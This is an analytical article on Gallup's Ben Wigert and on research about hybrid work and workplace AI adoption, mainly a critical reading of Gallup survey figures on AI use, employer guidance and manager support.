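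Bloom and colleagues found no difference in performance reviews over the next two years. Because a small study can miss a real difference, they also tested whether they could rule out a large one. In each of the four reviews, which were graded from 1 to 5, the confidence intervals excluded any difference greater than about 0.15 of a grade. For the 653 engineers, they ruled out a 10% change in lines of code written, a crude measure of programming but one that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. They found no difference in promotions either, though for two of the four periods they couldn't exclude a gap of two percentage points.

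The trial supports Wigert's claims that hybrid work makes employees more satisfied and less likely to leave. At least for Trip.com, it is also better evidence than the correlations that Makridis and Schloetzer attributed to other factors. It does not support the idea that hybrid work raises productivity, since performance at the company stayed about the same. In 2023, 52% of hybrid workers surveyed by Gallup had mentioned higher productivity as a benefit, but Wigert and colleagues had written that "the jury is still out" on performance.

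As with the Great Detachment, many people who want to leave their employer stay. In Wigert and Agrawal's 2022 survey, six in ten exclusively remote employees and three in ten hybrid employees were "extremely likely" to change companies if they lost their flexibility. At Trip.com, half the employees had to keep coming in every day while their colleagues got two days at home, and 7.2% of the office group left within six months. The comparison is imperfect, because people who have never had a benefit may miss it less than people who lose it.

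Trip.com tested a mild form of hybrid work. Employees used only about 40% to 55% of the home days they were offered, so most stayed home roughly one day a week, usually Friday. Bloom and colleagues think the results would probably apply to schedules with two to four office days a week, but are unsure about schedules with more remote work.

The trial didn't test team charters, planned office days, regular reviews or training for managers. The company chose the home days and assigned people by birthday, so half of a team could be at home on a Wednesday while the other half was in the office. Wigert probably wouldn't recommend that arrangement, but it reduced quitting without hurting performance. Teams may do even better if they write their own rules, but a company can apparently get a good part of the benefit just by letting people work from home on Fridays.

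## Gallup's surveys of AI at work and Wigert's part in them

Wigert has said far less about AI than about burnout or hybrid work. His clearest statement on it is two short paragraphs in a December 2024 article, when he and a colleague thought employees' use of AI had stalled. He discusses whether employees use AI and how well employers prepare them for it, and he seems to have published nothing on AI alignment or catastrophic risk.

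Wigert's colleagues wrote most of what Gallup has published on AI at work. Kate Den Houter reported the 2024 survey, Ryan Pendell reported the next one in June 2025 with help from Andy Kemp, and Kemp has written most of the updates since then. Harter often explains the results to journalists. None of the articles on Gallup's author page for Wigert has a title about AI alone. The newest article on that page came out three months before Gallup first reported a large rise in AI use.

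### How Gallup measures AI use

Gallup started asking employees in 2023 how often they use AI in their role. According to The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026), employees choose one of seven answers, ranging from never to daily. The five in between are a few times a week, month or year, once a year, and less than yearly. *Artificial Intelligence*, Gallup's running summary of its results, defines frequent AI use as a few times a week or more, and total AI use as a few times a year or more.

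Total use is a broad measure that counts both an accountant who asks a chatbot for help three times a year and a programmer who uses one all day. Someone who tried AI once is counted neither in total use nor in the group that never uses it.

The respondents are members of the Gallup Panel who work full or part time for organizations in the United States. Recent samples have been large, and O'Brien and Sanders (2026) report in *Meet a 70-year-old Home Depot store associate who uses AI* that the late 2025 survey included 22,368 employees and had a margin of error of one percentage point. Gallup runs these surveys on the web, so they presumably miss panel members without internet access, who are probably among the least likely to use AI.

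Gallup separately asks employees whether, to the best of their knowledge, their employer has introduced AI tools to improve how it works. At first they could answer only yes or no, and the share answering yes rose from 33% in May 2024 to 44% in May 2025. In the third quarter of 2025, Gallup added a "don't know" option, and the share answering yes fell to 37%, while 40% said no and 23% said they didn't know.

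The drop reflected a change in the question's format rather than a fall in adoption. As Kemp explained in *AI Use at Work Rises*, the old format had encouraged people to guess. Among those who gave a definite answer in the new format, 48% said yes, so adoption may well have kept growing. But the old figures can't be reliably converted into the new ones, and Gallup warns against comparing them directly. Among employees who don't manage anyone, 26% didn't know whether their employer had adopted AI, compared with 7% of leaders, whom Gallup defines as managers of managers.

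In August 2026, 49% of employees said their organization had introduced AI. Gallup at one point restates this as 49% of US organizations. That doesn't follow, because the survey counts employees, so a bank with 50,000 of them carries far more weight than a bakery with five.

### "AI Stalls in the Workplace"

The fourth of Wigert and Pendell's seven workplace challenges for 2025 concerned AI. They wrote that leaders had invested heavily in AI since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, but that nearly seven in ten employees never used it and only one in ten used it at least weekly. Both figures had hardly changed since 2023, while the share of employees who felt very prepared to work with AI had dropped six percentage points.

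They thought this could mean that leaders had not turned their ambitions for AI into clear direction or support. Some employees would start using AI on their own, but many wouldn't feel comfortable until they had a clear plan and training. Wigert usually makes a similar argument about burnout and performance, attributing most problems to the employer's management.

The numbers came from Den Houter's article *AI in the Workplace*. Pendell had also contributed to that article, so he may have drafted the passage on AI, although it carries Wigert's name.

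Den Houter had offered two explanations for the six-point drop, but Wigert and Pendell left out one of them, a "reality check". An employee who had only read about chatbots in 2023 might have felt ready for them, then tried one on real work in 2024 and found it harder than expected. That employee would feel less prepared despite knowing more. The survey results can't show whether the drop came from this or from a lack of direction.

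Wigert didn't mention AI in the Steelcase interview, which also dates from December 2024. When the host asked what was causing the disruption at work, he named employees' higher expectations, more demanding customers, and leaders' reassessment of what it takes to compete. Leaving out AI made sense if he thought few people were using it, though the host didn't ask about it either.

AI probably belongs on that list now. In Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, based on a February 2026 survey, 27% of employees in organizations that had adopted AI reported highly disruptive change in the past year, compared with 17% of other employees. Employees in organizations with AI were more likely to report both hiring and layoffs. Among employers with at least 10,000 staff, however, 33% of employees in organizations with AI reported cuts and 30% reported growth, compared with 23% and 36%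 in those without it. AI may not have caused the difference, since a company already restructuring may adopt AI as part of the same plan.

### Had AI use really stalled?

The table shows how AI use developed. The adoption figures from August 2025 onward use the new question.

| Survey | Total AI use | Frequent AI use | Daily AI use | Organizational AI adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 21% | 11% | not reported | not reported |
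| Spring 2024 | about 27% | about 10% | 4% | 33% |
| Spring 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% | 44% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% | 37% |
| November 2025 | 46% | 26% | 12% | 38% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% | 41% |
| May 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% | 47% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% | 49% |

The 2024 total of 27% is an estimate, based on The Common Sense's report that total use rose 13 points in the year to spring 2025. It is consistent with the 26% that WCBM's *AI use on the job rising, but fast adoption faces speed bumps* gives for private-sector employees in early 2024.

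Gallup seems to have asked the same question throughout. Den Houter described it in the same words as the later articles, and Gallup puts the 2023 and 2024 results in one series with the rest. But she reported different parts of the scale: the shares of people who never used AI and who used it at least weekly. Neither share changed much from 2023 to 2024. Total use, which also includes people who use AI a few times a month or a few times a year, apparently rose by about six points.

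Wigert and Pendell's two figures left out occasional users, the group where the next rise in use was already starting. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, followed individual employees in Gallup's surveys and found that the growth after 2024 came mainly from occasional users becoming frequent ones. By mid-2025, one in three occasional users was becoming a frequent user from one survey to the next.

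Their figures, from a survey in spring 2024, were also about seven months old when they published them in December. By the following spring, total use had reached 40%, so they were probably reporting a stall during the fastest growth Gallup has recorded. They did write that adoption was lagging "so far", and they made no forecast.

The growth mostly took place in offices. In Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years*, Pendell reported that 27% of white-collar employees used AI frequently, up 12 points in a year, while among production and front-line workers the share had gone from 11% in 2023 to 9% in 2025. For them, AI use really had stalled. (The trade publication behind HR Brew's *New data reveals AI use has doubled in the last two years* (2025) gave the 27% as the figure for all US employees, which was actually 19%.)

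The gap in AI use between remote-capable and other jobs remained wide. Kemp reports in *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* that total use rose from 28% in 2023 to 66% in late 2025 in remote-capable jobs, and from 15% to 32% in other jobs.

### Did employers give too little direction?

Wigert and Pendell's other claim has held up better. In 2024, only 15% of employees said their employer had communicated a clear plan for AI, and 70% said it had no guidance or policy on using it. The share reporting a clear plan rose to 22% in 2025 and 26% in August 2026. At first, the share who said their employer had guidelines or a policy barely changed from 2024, and was 30% in spring 2025.

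One comparison in Den Houter's article exaggerates how badly leaders communicated. She noted that 93% of human resources chiefs at Fortune 500 companies said their organization had begun using AI, while 33% of employees said the same, and concluded that most workers were unaware of these efforts. But most Americans don't work for Fortune 500 companies, so many of the employees who answered no were probably right.

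The figures for a clear plan may also be too low. Makridis describes the 15% as employees who strongly agreed that their employer had communicated one. If so, the other 85% included people who agreed less strongly, and Gallup overstates the problem when it says three in four employees now report having no clear plan.

In August 2026, 53% of employees used AI and 26% reported a clear plan, so at least about half of users were managing without one. Employees evidently needed less guidance to get started than Wigert, Pendell and Den Houter expected. However, Wigert and Pendell wrote more about comfort than use, and people can use a tool every day without feeling comfortable with it.

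In Kemp's *Manager Support Drives Employee AI Adoption*, 44% of people who don't use AI said their main reason was that they didn't believe it could help with their work. Only 16% mainly blamed a lack of access, and 10% a lack of knowledge. Kemp concludes that employers need to show people what AI can do for their particular jobs. That is reasonable advice for employers of office workers who have never thought of using AI to summarize a contract, but roofers who say AI can't help them much may be right.

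Leaders may find this hard to see because AI is more useful for their own work. In spring 2026, 51% of leaders used AI frequently, compared with 36% of managers and 26% of employees who don't manage anyone. In 2023, the figures were 17%, 15% and 9%.

### Manager support

Gallup mainly attributes differences in AI use to managers. It asks employees in organizations that have adopted AI whether their manager actively supports the team's use of it. The share who strongly agreed rose from 28% in 2025 to 36% by May 2026. Gallup compares these employees with the others, and the table shows how many times as likely those who strongly agreed were to give each answer. Most rows have two figures for 2026 because Gallup's running summary and its *AI and Workplace Productivity* report slightly different ones.

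| Answer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI a few times a week or more | 2.1 | 1.7 or 1.8 |
| Strongly agrees that the employer's AI tools are useful | 6.5 | not reported |
| Strongly agrees that AI gives more chances to do what they do best | 8.8 | 7.4 or 7.8 |
| Strongly agrees that AI has transformed how work gets done | not reported | 8.7 or 9.3 |

The higher figure for frequent use in 2026 comes from comparing 78% among people with strong support from their manager with 44% among those without it. The difference is large, but many people without that support still use AI regularly.

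The biggest ratios are easy to misread because they start from very low percentages. In May 2026, only 14% of employees in organizations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work got done there. If employees with supportive managers were 9.3 times as likely to strongly agree, then about 33% of them did, compared with about 3.5% of the rest. Most employees with supportive managers therefore still did not strongly agree.

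Manager support is also linked much more weakly to what people do than to what they think, which is suspicious. Some people readily choose "strongly agree" on any survey, and others almost never do. This difference would raise all the ratios that compare one such answer with another, but would have less effect on a question about how often people use AI.

The causation could easily run the other way. A manager whose team already uses AI every day has AI use to support, and an enthusiastic employee is more likely to notice and appreciate that support. The type of job probably matters too. In August 2026, 44% of employees in technology used AI daily, compared with 8% to 17% in most industries. Managers at software companies presumably encourage it more than managers in retail do. Jones (2026) reported for Gallup in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that AI users were more likely to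 hold good jobs already.

Harter's explanation, in CFO Dive, is that managers promote AI effectively because they work closely with employees and usually know what their jobs involve. That is plausible, and managers very likely make some difference, but the surveys can't show how much.

The same problem affects Gallup's figures on engagement. According to HR Dive, 48% of employees whose managers supported AI use were engaged in the first half of 2026, compared with 30% of those who didn't report such support. A manager who helps people with AI probably also helps them with other things, so the difference may have little to do with AI.

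Kemp sometimes makes this kind of objection himself. In *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, 90% of employees who used AI for seven or more purposes said it improved their productivity, compared with 45% of those with one or two. He cautioned that this "does not prove" that adding uses would help, since people who find AI valuable may look for more uses, and some jobs offer more opportunities than others. The same caution applies equally to manager support, though he chose a title saying that such support "drives" adoption.

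Gallup's evidence on productivity also comes from employees' own estimates. In May 2026, 65% of employees in organizations with AI said it had improved their productivity. Kemp compared a similar result from February with studies in four countries in which chief executives reported that AI had done little for productivity over the past three years. He thinks AI speeds up individual tasks but most organizations haven't redesigned their work around it. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent users reported spending less time on searching and writing, but most noticed no change in collaboration or mental effort. Employees' estimates may be right, but few employees have probably timed the same task with and without AI.

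### A closer look at cause

Makridis, who works for Gallup and holds university posts, came closer to testing causation. He used data on more than 30,000 employees from 2023 to early 2026. Those who said their employer had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently, after he accounted for demographic differences and other management practices.

Employees who received better feedback were also more likely to see a clear strategy. Makridis suggests that people judge whether there is a strategy more by how managers communicate day to day than by formal announcements. This fits Wigert's emphasis on regular conversations with a manager. If so, the question about strategy may partly measure whether someone has a good manager.

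Makridis then examined whether frequent AI use went along with higher engagement when the employer had a clear strategy. At first, a clear strategy appeared to improve the link by 0.21 standard deviations. The figure fell to 0.06 when he compared the same people with themselves at different times, which removes lasting differences such as temperament. Most of the apparent benefit had therefore come from differences between people.

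His results on burnout were less encouraging. Frequent use without a clear strategy was associated with burnout 0.115 standard deviations higher, and a clear strategy reduced this by 0.074. Makridis describes the link as reversing, but by these figures burnout was still about 0.04 higher. Among people who changed employers, a clear strategy again removed most, but not all, of the extra burnout.

These comparisons over time concern engagement and burnout, so they don't show that a supportive manager or a clear strategy gets more people to use AI. The 27-point difference is still a correlation.

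Gallup has a commercial reason to prefer the explanation based on managers. It sells courses for managers and a consulting service called AI Readiness and Adoption, advertised with the line "Your People Aren't Ready for the AI Revolution". In its running summary, Gallup calls manager support "the strongest driver of widespread adoption". *AI and Workplace Productivity*, however, lists manager support and how well AI fits into existing workflows as the two conditions most strongly associated with frequent use. The second description is more accurate, and it could lead an employer to check whether the software works with its other systems before paying to train anyone.
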